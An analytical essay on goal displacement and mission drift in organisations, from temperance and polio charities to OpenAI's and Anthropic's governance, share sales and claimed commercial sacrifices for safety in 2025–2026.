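Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos came closer to such a test in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024). They studied 30 US cities that had run 73 randomised trials with the Behavioral Insights Team, a group that helps governments test small changes in how they communicate. A typical trial compared two versions of a letter or email to residents. The researchers later checked whether each city had adopted the version it had tested.

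The cities had adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases. Adoption depended much more on whether the city had already been sending out that kind of communication before the trial than on the strength of the evidence, which did not strongly predict it. Cities adopted the tested version 67% of the time when they already sent that kind of communication, but only 12% of the time when it was new.

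DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia. A city that already sends a yearly letter about taxes only has to keep the new wording, but to repeat a new letter it has to find the staff and money. The comparison is not an experiment, and some of the new messages may have been for campaigns that nobody needed to repeat. The study is also about adopting small improvements, which is easier than closing a programme that people have worked on for years.

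D.A.R.E. and No Lean Season may each have simply taken the option that required less work. D.A.R.E. had thousands of trained officers, regular places in school timetables and agreements between police and schools, so it was easier to give the officers new lessons than to send them back to other duties. Evidence Action said that it decided to retest No Lean Season in 2018 partly because the staff and the partner were already in place. Once it no longer had the partner, continuing the programme took more work than ending it.

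## Changing the mission instead of the method

School officials who kept D.A.R.E. for the sake of relations with the police had given it a new purpose, by which it no longer fell short. Any organisation can do the same. If the vaccination charity decides that its mission is to make parents aware of vaccines, vaccinating 80 children in 100 no longer counts as falling short, although 20 remain unprotected.

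Changing the mission goes further than lowering the target from 100 to 80, because the charity may stop counting vaccinated children at all. But it can also be sensible, since a charity that has wiped out the disease it was fighting has to find something else to do or close.

### How means turn into ends

Goal displacement occurs when people come to value a means to their goal for its own sake. Merton explained how this happens in offices that run on rules, in an essay first published in 1940 and included in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). An office needs its staff to behave reliably, so it encourages devotion to the rules. To be safe, it encourages more devotion than the work requires. The staff then apply the rules even in cases the rule-makers never imagined.

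Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted the American explorer Richard Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had applied to become a US citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled on an American ship with an American expedition. They had an argument for this, since treating Byrd's base as American soil would have meant taking a position on a territorial claim, which was not their job. But the ruling did not serve whatever purpose the residence rule had.

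Robert Michels charged that socialist parties had put their own survival first. This is a larger kind of displacement, in which the organisation itself becomes the goal. In Michels, *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book, he argued that a mass party cannot run itself through meetings of all its members, so it hires officials, who gradually escape the members' control. Even radical socialists accepted this. They saw the organisation as the only way to reach socialism, so protecting it felt the same as protecting the revolution.

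The officials also had careers to protect. Of the 141 students at the German Social Democrats' party school in 1910–11, 52 were already experienced employees of the labour movement and 49 got jobs in the party or the unions as soon as the course ended. The other 40 went back to manual labour, which Michels noted people in their position tended to resent. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) is critical of Michels but accepts that professional officials tend to take over large parties. But that does not prove the officials have abandoned the mission, since they may believe in it as much as anyone.

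Three other processes are easy to confuse with goal displacement. In goal succession, an organisation openly adopts a new mission because it has achieved the old one or can no longer achieve it. In mission drift, an organisation's activities gradually move away from its declared mission. In decoupling, an idea from a 1977 paper by John Meyer and Brian Rowan, an organisation keeps a declared mission or policy for outsiders to see while its daily work follows something else. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, gives the example of oil companies that heavily advertise their investments in alternative energy, which are a minor part of their business.

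| Process | Declared mission | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal displacement | Usually stays | A rule, or survival, matters more than the goal it was meant to serve | Nurses turn away children who have lost their record cards |
| Goal succession | Changes openly | The work follows the new mission | The disease disappears and the charity takes up clean water |
| Mission drift | Stays, at least at first | The work moves away little by little | New clinics open only where parents can pay |
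| Decoupling | Stays | Possibly nothing, since the gap may have been there from the start | An office for remote villages publishes plans but has no nurses |

An organisation can show several of these patterns at once. A charity might gradually shift its work to richer towns because its managers have come to care mostly about its survival, while keeping its office for remote villages open to reassure donors.

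### A foundation that beat its disease

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis is the classic case of goal succession. President Franklin Roosevelt, who was disabled by what doctors had diagnosed as polio, founded it in 1938. By 1955 it had spent about $233 million on the care of polio patients and had paid for the development and trial of Jonas Salk's vaccine. The vaccine succeeded in that trial, and American cases fell from about 58,000 in 1952 to fewer than 6,000 in 1957.

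The foundation still had a national network of local chapters and a famous fundraising campaign, but much less polio to fight. In 1958 it announced that it would turn to birth defects and arthritis. It later dropped arthritis, and as the March of Dimes it still works on the health of mothers and babies.

The sociologist David Sills interviewed the foundation's volunteers for *The Volunteers* (1957), before the foundation announced the change. He expected it to find a new purpose, partly because many volunteers already valued it for more than its work on polio. Their attachment would have helped it carry on whether or not birth defects were the best use of its money, so its survival is weak evidence that it chose well.

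The foundation's original mission was not entirely finished either. Three decades later, polio was still paralysing hundreds of thousands of children a year in other countries. The foundation had nearly achieved its mission if that meant only protecting Americans, but most of the work of defeating polio remained. Whether an organisation has succeeded can depend on how broadly its mission is interpreted, and its leaders usually decide that themselves.

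### Pensions, but not the ones the movement wanted

In 1933 Francis Townsend, a retired doctor in California, proposed that the government pay $200 a month to nearly everyone over 60, funded by a 2% tax on transactions. Recipients would have to stop working and spend the money within the month, which he thought would also end the Depression.

At the movement's peak, his supporters had around 7,000 clubs and two million paid-up members, according to *Sweep the Nation by Song* (Buck, 2022). *The Townsend Plan* (UCI School of Social Sciences, 2024) gives 8,000 clubs and the same number of members. The movement itself claimed far more members, over 3.5 million by 1936 according to the encyclopedia entry *Townsend Plan* and five million at its peak according to another entry, *Townsend Clubs*. The lower figure is safer, since the movement was trying to frighten Congress and had reason to exaggerate.

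Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935. When regular benefits began in 1940, the maximum was $41.20 a month (Los Angeles Times, 1985), about a fifth of what Townsend wanted. The movement had helped to put pensions on the political agenda, and pressure for its plan may have made the cheaper Social Security Act easier to pass. But by its own standard, the movement still had a large mission shortfall.

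One might therefore have expected the movement to fight on, and for some years it did. Buck finds that it grew after 1935 and that its influence began to wane only in the late 1940s. *Townsend Clubs* attributes the decline partly to the growing effectiveness of Social Security and partly to quarrels over whom to support for president in 1936. The quarrels are a weak explanation for a decline that came ten years later. Social Security may have mattered more, but the decline began before Congress amended the system in 1950.

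In 1955, Messinger used the example of a declining movement to show how an organisation can remain intact after the movement behind it has lost momentum. According to a later summary by Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash, cited in Rollins's *Have You Heard the Tramping of the New Crusade?* (2005), this movement's organisation sold products for old people to its members and became mainly a social club, which faded out in the early 1980s.

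The movement had always relied on selling things. In its best years it sold badges, tyre covers and licence plates, and used card parties and quilting bees to attract people to meetings. Time reported that, during a congressional investigation in 1936, the committee's lawyer said 99% of the revenue of the movement's newspaper came from advertisements for patent medicines. He was hostile to the movement, but the products and parties were clearly there from early on. So although this looks like goal displacement, with fundraising and socialising replacing the campaign, those activities may simply have remained when the campaign faded, without anyone deciding to put them first.

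### A temperance union that kept its doctrine

The Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), founded in 1874, helped win the 1919 constitutional amendment that banned alcohol across the United States. After the country repealed the ban in 1933, the WCTU could have tried to keep its better-off supporters by accepting moderate drinking, but it went on demanding total abstinence.

Gusfield (1955), in *Social Structure and Moral Reform*, found that local leaders of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union increasingly came from lower down the social scale between 1885 and 1950. He argued that the union had once offered temperance as a solution to the problems of underprivileged groups, but that after the repeal of Prohibition its doctrine came to express moral indignation at upper-middle-class life.

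Rollins takes Gusfield's later work to show that the union adapted deliberately, by recruiting working-class and lower-middle-class women with more conservative religious views. On this account, the union responded to a shortage of resources by replacing its supporters and keeping its mission. But the same pattern would have appeared without any strategy if richer women left once drinking became respectable and the remaining members took over their posts. Rollins also points out that Gusfield did not consider the leaders' ages when he judged their social class.

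Replacing supporters eventually stopped working. According to Rollins's dissertation, the union had 13,000 dues-paying members in either 1988 or 1998 (the text gives one year and its source note the other), about 8,000 in 2000 and 4,400 in 2004. Youth membership fell from 807 in 1999 to 395 in 2003.

Rollins spent two years attending the union's meetings and questioning its members. They still opposed all drinking, lobbied politicians and supported the tiny Prohibition Party, but they also held colouring contests, collected toys and made dolls for orphans. A proclamation for the union's 125th anniversary mentioned encouraging restaurants to serve good food without alcohol, but not banning alcohol. The union honoured restaurants for this, including McDonald's, Burger King and Taco Bell, which already sold no alcohol.

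The union also seemed content with the kind of members it had. Its national president said that it aimed its recruitment at Christian women over 45. An officer of one state union told Rollins that they did not want mostly young women, and added, "We like it the way it is."

Rollins calls this goal displacement, and the restaurant awards are a good example, since the union was almost certain to find restaurants that already qualified. It is less clear that the members had failed to learn from defeat. Rollins thinks they knew how powerful the alcohol industry was and how attached Americans were to drinking. Some may have regarded abstinence as a religious duty, to be upheld whether or not anybody listened, so falling membership would have saddened them but given them no reason to change the doctrine.

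### Why some organisations fail for years without closing

Marshall Meyer and Lynne Zucker explained such survival more generally in *Permanently Failing Organizations* (1989). They defined permanent failure as low performance combined with high persistence. Their examples include colleges that never fill their classrooms and unprofitable firms that need government help. These organisations survive because many people depend on them for something other than good results.

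Suppose a factory loses $2 million a year. Its workers earn $20 million in total and could earn only $15 million elsewhere. The owner would save $2 million by closing it, but the workers would lose $5 million. They would be better off taking a $2 million pay cut to keep it open, and the local shopkeepers and the mayor would probably support them. If they succeed, the factory may go on for years without making a profit, even if everyone who saved it knows how badly it is doing.

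An organisation with a mission may be more exposed to this than a factory, whose owner wants better results and has the power to demand them. If the vaccination charity performs badly, its nurses, its landlord and the town that hosts its headquarters still benefit from it. Unvaccinated children in distant villages suffer, but they have no vote on its board. Donors could act for the children, but only if they know the charity is performing badly.

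Meyer and Zucker also pointed out that older organisations are less likely to close, although they perform no better. One explanation is that organisations gather more dependants as they age. Another is that the fragile ones close first. Suppose there are 100 new organisations, half with a 40% chance of closing in any year and half with a 5% chance. About 23% will close in the first year, but only about 10% of those still open at the start of the fifth will close during it, even though no organisation has become safer. So falling closure rates alone are not good evidence that dependants keep old organisations open.

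The theory fits the WCTU only partly. Jobs cannot explain much, since only three of the union's national posts were paid. Members stood to lose one another's company and a shared religious life. Rollins also argues that a failing college is bad at something other colleges do well, whereas nobody in America was succeeding at prohibition. She calls the union a "permanently dying organization" because its goal was dying too. A failing college can learn by comparing itself with better ones, but the union had no successful rival to copy.

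### Is drift always a failure?

In a 2011 newspaper article, Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on small loans to the poor, accused several microfinance lenders of "mission drift", meaning that they had turned from serving the poor to pursuing profit. Critics of mission drift argue that an organisation's declared mission is a promise, because of which donors give money, staff accept lower pay and governments grant tax breaks. If leaders can change the purpose whenever results are bad, no result will count against them. The change also tends to favour influential people over the poorer people the organisation set out to help.

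Grimes and colleagues reply that drift can be a useful adaptation. They define it differently, as a mismatch that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they think it is. Outsiders judge both whether it is true to itself and whether it is keeping up with change, and it can do one without the other. Blockbuster, the video rental chain, kept its identity while its customers moved to newer services. It began to notice the change in 1999 but did not offer online DVD rental until 2004. Netflix repeatedly changed its core business and prospered.

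They also predict that an organisation with very little money will change its core activities to suit its funders, and one with a lot will change them to pursue its leaders' pet projects, so those in the middle should stay closest to their original purpose. The kibbutzim that gave up equal pay when their shared wealth ran out fit the prediction about organisations with little money.

The paper illustrates its theory with examples but does not test its predictions. Most of the examples are companies whose fate is already known, which makes it easy to call Netflix's changes adaptive and Blockbuster's inadequate. A video company that keeps its customers has also largely done what it exists to do, but a charity can please its donors without helping anybody. Grimes and colleagues study how outsiders judge an organisation, and good publicity could improve that judgement without any change in the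 organisation's work. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether drift that helps an organisation also helps society. Michels would have agreed with what their argument does show, that changing the mission can keep an organisation alive.

A better defence of changing a mission is that the original one may rest on a mistake. Suppose the vaccination charity learns that dirty water kills ten times as many children in its district as the disease it vaccinates against, and that wells are cheap. If its founders wanted to save children's lives, staying with vaccines out of loyalty to the charter would itself be a kind of goal displacement.

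### Telling learning from drift

Any change of mission after a bad result invites suspicion, so it helps to ask whether the evidence supports the new goal in particular. A failed trial of text reminders is a reason to drop the reminders, but it does not show that raising awareness is worthwhile. The figures on child deaths would support digging wells, and they would be more convincing if the charity had collected them before its disappointing vaccination results came in. The polio foundation had excellent evidence that its old work was nearly done in America, but that alone was not a reason to choose birth defects as its new cause.

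It also matters whether the new goal is easier or harder to check. Moving from vaccinating children to raising "awareness" makes failure harder to detect, as would replacing a fixed limit in an AI developer's safety policy with a promise to use good judgement. But how easy a goal is to check can be a misleading guide to its worth. Anyone can count restaurants that serve no alcohol, but giving them awards was an empty goal for the WCTU because success was guaranteed. Birth defects are an important problem, but they have many causes, so progress against them is harder to see than a fall in polio cases. A better test is whether the organisation could fail at its new goal and whether outsiders would notice.

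A final way to tell whether a change of mission is drift is to look at what happens to the people the organisation used to serve. This is more useful than asking whether staff gain, because they gain from almost any change that keeps the organisation open, including good ones. But if the main effect is that managers keep their jobs or escape blame, the change is probably drift.

Researchers have treated larger loans as a sign that a microfinance lender is moving to richer clients, but loans can also grow because the original borrowers have done well and come back for more. The size of first loans to new borrowers would help to separate the two explanations. A lender whose average loan has risen from $150 to $300 is probably still reaching poor people if its first loans are still about $100, but probably not if they have risen to $250.

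An organisation that has changed its goal for good reasons can keep publishing results for the old one. If the vaccination charity switches to providing wells, it can still report how many of the district's children are vaccinated, so that parents and donors can see whether fewer are vaccinated as a result.

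## AI developers and commercial shortfalls

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, face much the same suspicion as the microfinance lenders, that a mission meant to benefit others is giving way to profit. The obvious check is what each company gave up when its mission and its income conflicted. This check is harder to apply than it was with the olive oil mills, because Anthropic argues that it can best improve how the whole industry builds AI by being a leading developer, and OpenAI has long made a similar case. If they are right, commercial success also serves the mission, so choosing income is not clear evidence that a company is putting profit first.

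### OpenAI's board against its staff and investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In its 2018 charter, it declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building such systems first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Doing this could be very costly for a company. OpenAI has not done it so far, and it decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

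In 2019 OpenAI's nonprofit created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company and did not have to make money for investors. OpenAI advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no vote, but it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. Altman was back within five days, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat.

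Altman's dismissal from OpenAI shows that the board's legal power had little effect once the staff were ready to leave, just as a kibbutz that voted for equal pay could not keep its engineers. It is weaker evidence that investors' interests prevailed over the mission, because the directors never said they were choosing safety over money. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, a law firm's review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety or finances. The employees' motives were probably mixed. Many stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, but they may also have thought that the mission had better prospects under Altman than in a company with no staff.

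### OpenAI since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a US company form whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. It also removed the limits on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that these directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would largely be reviewing their own decisions.

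OpenAI had planned to end its nonprofit's control of the company, but dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, therefore has its present powers partly because of those talks.

Whether the foundation got a fair price is disputed. Its old claim on profits above the limits would have had value only if OpenAI became spectacularly profitable, in which case it would have been worth an enormous amount. In *AI #161 Part 2*, the AI commentator Zvi regards the deal as a theft from the nonprofit. He also objects to the foundation's plan to invest at least $1 billion in a year across life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience", because he thinks it neglects the foundation's purpose of making advanced AI go well.

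OpenAI may have made a costly choice more recently. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the company held back a new model after poor results in safety evaluations, and that Altman signalled it would not list on the stock market while safety risks were mounting. OpenAI chose both delays, but postponing the listing may have cost it little. The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI’s explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that share prices were volatile and other companies were also postponing their listings.

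### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after it raised more than $107 billion from the public and a group of large technology companies, the most any company has raised in this way. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that former OpenAI researchers founded the company in 2021 because they doubted that OpenAI would develop AI safely.

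Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Willison (2026) found that its 2021 founding document gave its purpose as responsibly developing AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions changed the ending to "for the long term benefit of humanity". Both wordings give the directors wide discretion. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue them for balancing profit and purpose badly, so the general public cannot enforce the stated purpose.

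Anthropic's real protection against investors is how it fills its seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company's success, chooses three directors. Shareholders elect three more, and Anthropic's seven co-founders together control 50.1% of those votes through a single special share, however many shares the public buys. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but it can't be sure of that seat because the nominee needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

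According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first draft of Anthropic's prospectus left control with the trust, and Anthropic added the founders' special share in a later draft. The share has no expiry date, but it lapses after a transition period if fewer than three founders remain. If the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's shares.

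This arrangement makes it very hard for investors to force Anthropic to put profit first, but it also strengthens the people the trust is supposed to oversee. Zvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If the founders came to care more about growth than safety, the trustees might find their legal powers as hard to use as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.

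### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its prospectus public on 26 October 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the company had warned in a draft the previous month that its structure could lead to decisions "that may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 mentions of the "Company Purpose" in the public version, which gives no assurance that the company will achieve that purpose.

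The prospectus's warnings about the mission are weak evidence of what Anthropic would give up for it. Companies list everything that could hurt their shares because investors may sue over an omitted risk, so a company gives up almost nothing by including a warning about its mission. Anthropic promises only to balance the interests of shareholders, the people it affects and the public, without saying how much profit it would give up for a given gain in safety. Zvi's impression is that the prospectus understates Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

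Anthropic's legal form does not seem to have deterred investors, although Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that it might make some of them discount the shares. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they ended the first day at $97.17. Buyers may have expected the company to make few expensive sacrifices, or to grow so much that they would hardly matter.

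### What Anthropic says it has given up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says the company has given up revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead at many points for the sake of its mission. For examples, he links to his 21 October post replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the post lists nine decisions from the previous year. For each decision, it matters how much it cost, whether Anthropic chose it, and whether a company interested only in profit might have done the same.

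The dispute with the Pentagon is the strongest example. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that Anthropic let the military use its AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Hegseth said the Pentagon would end Anthropic's contract and label the company a threat to national security if it did not agree by 5:01 p.m. on 27 February. *Apokalipsa na własnych warunkach* (2026), a Polish profile of Amodei published by Spider's Web, reports these details.

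Anthropic let the deadline pass. The president ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. The contract was worth at most $200 million, about 4% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. The designation was more dangerous because it could drive away commercial customers. Months later the company was still warning investors of possible "material revenue losses", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The government had announced these penalties beforehand, so Anthropic knew roughly what might happen if it refused.

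The refusal also brought in customers. Claude reached first place in Apple's app store, and for a time a million people a day signed up. A sacrifice should be judged by what the company thought it was risking, so the new customers do not make the decision less of a sacrifice unless Amodei expected them, and the refusal would have been a reckless way to advertise.

Critics object that Anthropic had not refused military work in general. According to Tech Trenches' *I Was Wrong About Anthropic*, American forces used Claude, through the software company Palantir, to analyse intelligence in the war with Iran that began the day after the deadline. This is a fair correction to accounts of a company defying the army, but the military work is consistent with a mission that acts as a limit, since Anthropic ruled out two uses and kept selling Claude for the rest.

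### Models and customers turned away

Amodei's next best example is Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release one to the public until June, when it had better safeguards. Until then, it gave access only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences. Amodei thinks Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

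The delay was voluntary, but its cost is hard to see in the accounts. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, even though most customers had no access to the model for much of that time. Revenue might have risen faster without the delay. But a company interested only in profit might also have hesitated to sell a tool that could help criminals break into its customers' computers, and the restricted release made the model famous. Masnick (2026) thinks the restricted release was somewhere between marketing hype and appropriate caution, which seems about right.

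The filters that stop people from using Claude to make biological weapons also block harmless requests. Dangerous requests are so rare that even a good filter mostly blocks innocent people. Suppose ten requests in a million are dangerous. A filter that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest turns away about 10,000 harmless requests. If catching the tenth means blocking 3%, it turns away about 30,000. Amodei, a former biologist, says that biologists joke about how strict the filters are and that competitors use this strictness to sell their own products. Anthropic gains some protection from liability, but it presumably loses scientific customers every day, with little publicity in return.

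Anthropic also refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate, which Amodei says costs it significant business. It has cut back distillation as well, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a more advanced one. Anthropic told investors that distillation brought in 5–7% of its revenue and that the cut in the third quarter was material, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. On quarterly revenue of about $17 billion, that share is roughly $0.8–1.2 billion, and Anthropic gave up part of it.

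However, an ordinary company would also hesitate to help rivals copy its product. Amodei says that distillation is generally not a major commercial threat and that his concern is national security. If he is right about the commercial threat, curbing distillation is a real sacrifice; otherwise, it also helps the business.

| Decision | Main cost | Chosen or imposed | Possible commercial benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
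| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Contract lost, federal ban | Refusal chosen, penalties imposed | New consumers |
| Holding Mythos back | Part of a lead of several months | Chosen | Publicity, less liability |
| Strict biology filters | Scientific customers | Chosen | Less liability |
| Not selling to Chinese-controlled companies | Sales, amount unknown | Chosen | Less help for rivals |
| Curbing distillation | Part of 5–7% of revenue | Chosen | Harder to copy |
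| Making no image or video models | A market that others serve | Chosen | More computing power for other products |
| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | About $75 billion at the offer price | Chosen | Goodwill |
| Withdrawing two models in June 2026 | All sales of those models for a time | Imposed | None obvious |

The decision about image and video models comes from the prospectus, not Amodei's post. Anthropic said it wanted the computing power for research and safety, but a company short of computing power might drop a side business anyway. The stock is the largest sacrifice in the table and the easiest to value. Its figure includes shares that employees may receive later, and would be about $55 billion without them. Shareholders bear this cost together. The founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares to charity. They hold about 1.7 billion shares in total, according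 to the list in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so the pledge was worth roughly $113 billion at the offer price. The pledge gives them less reason to pursue personal wealth, though people who plan to give shares away still want them to be valuable.

In the last case, Anthropic was responding to the government rather than choosing a sacrifice. In June the government restricted exports of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer until the restrictions were lifted. Some critics thought Amodei had brought this on himself by warning about AI's dangers. Mint's *Did Dario Amodei's own AI warnings hand US Govt the justification* quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun: "One reaps what one sows." If the warnings did contribute, candour about danger harmed Anthropic in a way that a quieter company would have avoided.

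Several of Amodei's other examples are political, including Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety, and for controls on exporting chips to China. This support annoyed politicians and suppliers, but rules that bind every developer do not put Anthropic at a disadvantage, and export controls hold back its Chinese rivals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, went further in 2025 and accused Anthropic of frightening people to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that the company's leaders were sincere. They probably are, but sincere people can still give up more safety for growth than others would accept.

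### When growth slowed

In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had its first visible disappointment as a large company. Revenue rose by 47% to $16.96 billion, after growing by 144% in the previous quarter, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. Most companies would be very pleased with 47% growth in a quarter, but targets based on past results rise after good ones, and some backers had expected annualised sales of more than $100 billion by December. Some investors cut their estimate of the company's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

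Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* attributes the operating loss to higher computing costs, presumably because temporary discounts had ended. Zvi's explanation is that customers had been unimpressed by several of Anthropic's models while OpenAI's improved. The curbs on distillation can explain only a little of the slowdown. Even if they had cost Anthropic 7% of its potential revenue, growth without them would have been about 58%.

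Much of the response looked like that of an ordinary company. Anthropic and OpenAI both cut prices, and Anthropic released a new model, Opus 5.5, to keep up with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Amodei had earlier called on the industry to release new capabilities more slowly. The timing does not prove that the commercial slowdown caused the release, since Anthropic must have started work on the model well before it saw the figures.

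Anthropic did not resume selling freely to distillers. It told investors at a meeting that the lost revenue would also slow growth in the fourth quarter, according to *שווי מתחת ל־1.5 טריליון דולר*, an article in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Keeping the curbs counts modestly in the company's favour, because reversing them would have quickly improved the numbers just before the share sale. At the same meeting, Amodei repeated the company's commitment to safety but, according to one person who attended, avoided his usual warnings about human extinction. He may have been tactful, or he may have been saying what he thought investors wanted to hear.

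### Two lists of decisions

Calvin had also listed nine decisions that he thought were hard to reconcile with Anthropic's stated concern about safety. They included deals for about $500 billion of computing power, a project to design its own chips, and a draft federal law that would have overridden important state laws on AI. Amodei replied that the first two were ordinary business and that Anthropic could have handled the third better.

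The draft bill is the most awkward of these for Anthropic because Amodei counts the company's support for state laws among its sacrifices. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi argued that the company had put its business interests ahead of safety. Charlie Bullock, a more sympathetic expert, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and said that limiting the government's emergency powers might make sense if one did not trust the government to use them responsibly. The events of February and June gave Anthropic grounds for such distrust, but the limits would also have protected its revenue.

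In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list came at substantial cost, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make several of them. The two lists cannot show how often the mission prevails, because each man chose examples that suited him. That would require examining every major decision over a given period in which the mission and profit conflicted, including those neither man mentioned, but outsiders rarely hear about the cautious options a company rejected.

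Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* explains this more harshly, arguing that the company keeps its commitments only while they cost it little. It notes that Anthropic promised to pause development under certain conditions when it was worth about $4 billion, and dropped the promise when it was worth $380 billion. But the company had far more money by then, so it could better afford to pause. A better version of the argument is that the promise became more expensive to keep as its conditions came closer and competitors caught up, and that making it before it restrained anybody showed little about the company.

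### The missing bad years

All the sacrifices on Amodei's list came during rapid growth. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026. A company growing this fast can turn away customers and still beat last year's results. The sacrifices may be genuine, but Anthropic made them while it had money to spare, just as kibbutzim paid everyone equally while they had money to spare. The sacrifices don't show what Anthropic would do in a shortfall.

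The company's losses are not evidence of sacrifice either. It lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025 because it was buying computing power to grow. Its net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 is mostly an accounting effect, because it had borrowed with notes that convert into shares, and those shares had become more valuable.

Anthropic has a lot of financial slack. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale added about $105 billion. But it has also promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all on computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That would be about $90 billion a year if spread evenly over ten years, while a year at the third quarter's rate would bring in only $68 billion.

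Anthropic is more like the hospitals than the olive oil mills because its mission requires constant spending. If its revenue stopped growing, its reserves would cover the gap for some years. After that, its leaders would have to find money quickly, and strict biology filters and long safety tests would look much more expensive. The founders' special share protects them from shareholders who want the company to sell to everybody, but the company would still have to pay its cloud providers.

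On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not "bend to either business or political pressure", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The Pentagon dispute gives some reason to believe him about political pressure, but there is much less evidence about how Anthropic would respond to business pressure.

### Smaller developers that ran short

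OpenAI, an AI developer with a declared mission, ran short of money while it was still small. Its founders announced pledges of $1 billion in 2015, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations over the following years, and its leaders came to believe that they would need billions for computing. In 2019 they kept the mission but created a company that offered investors limited returns. In 2025, needing far more money, OpenAI removed the limits. Each change could be defended as necessary for the mission, but also gave investors a larger claim on the profits.

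Inflection AI was founded in 2022 as a public benefit corporation. It raised well over $1 billion and built Pi, a chatbot meant to be kind and supportive, but struggled to make money from it. In March 2024 two of its three founders and most of its roughly 70 employees moved to Microsoft, which paid about $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's technology. The remaining company turned to selling AI to businesses.

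Inflection had hardly been short of revenue long enough to test anyone's patience. Its staff could move to a richer employer within days, as OpenAI's staff had threatened to do four months earlier. Anthropic's researchers could presumably do the same.

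## AI developers and shortfalls against their own safety goals

A well-funded AI developer can still fall short on safety. For Anthropic and OpenAI, missing a safety goal is much closer to a mission shortfall than poor quarterly financial results are.

Many of these goals require safeguards to reach a certain standard before models reach a certain level of ability. A developer that is falling behind can improve its safeguards faster, slow its model development, or lower the standard.

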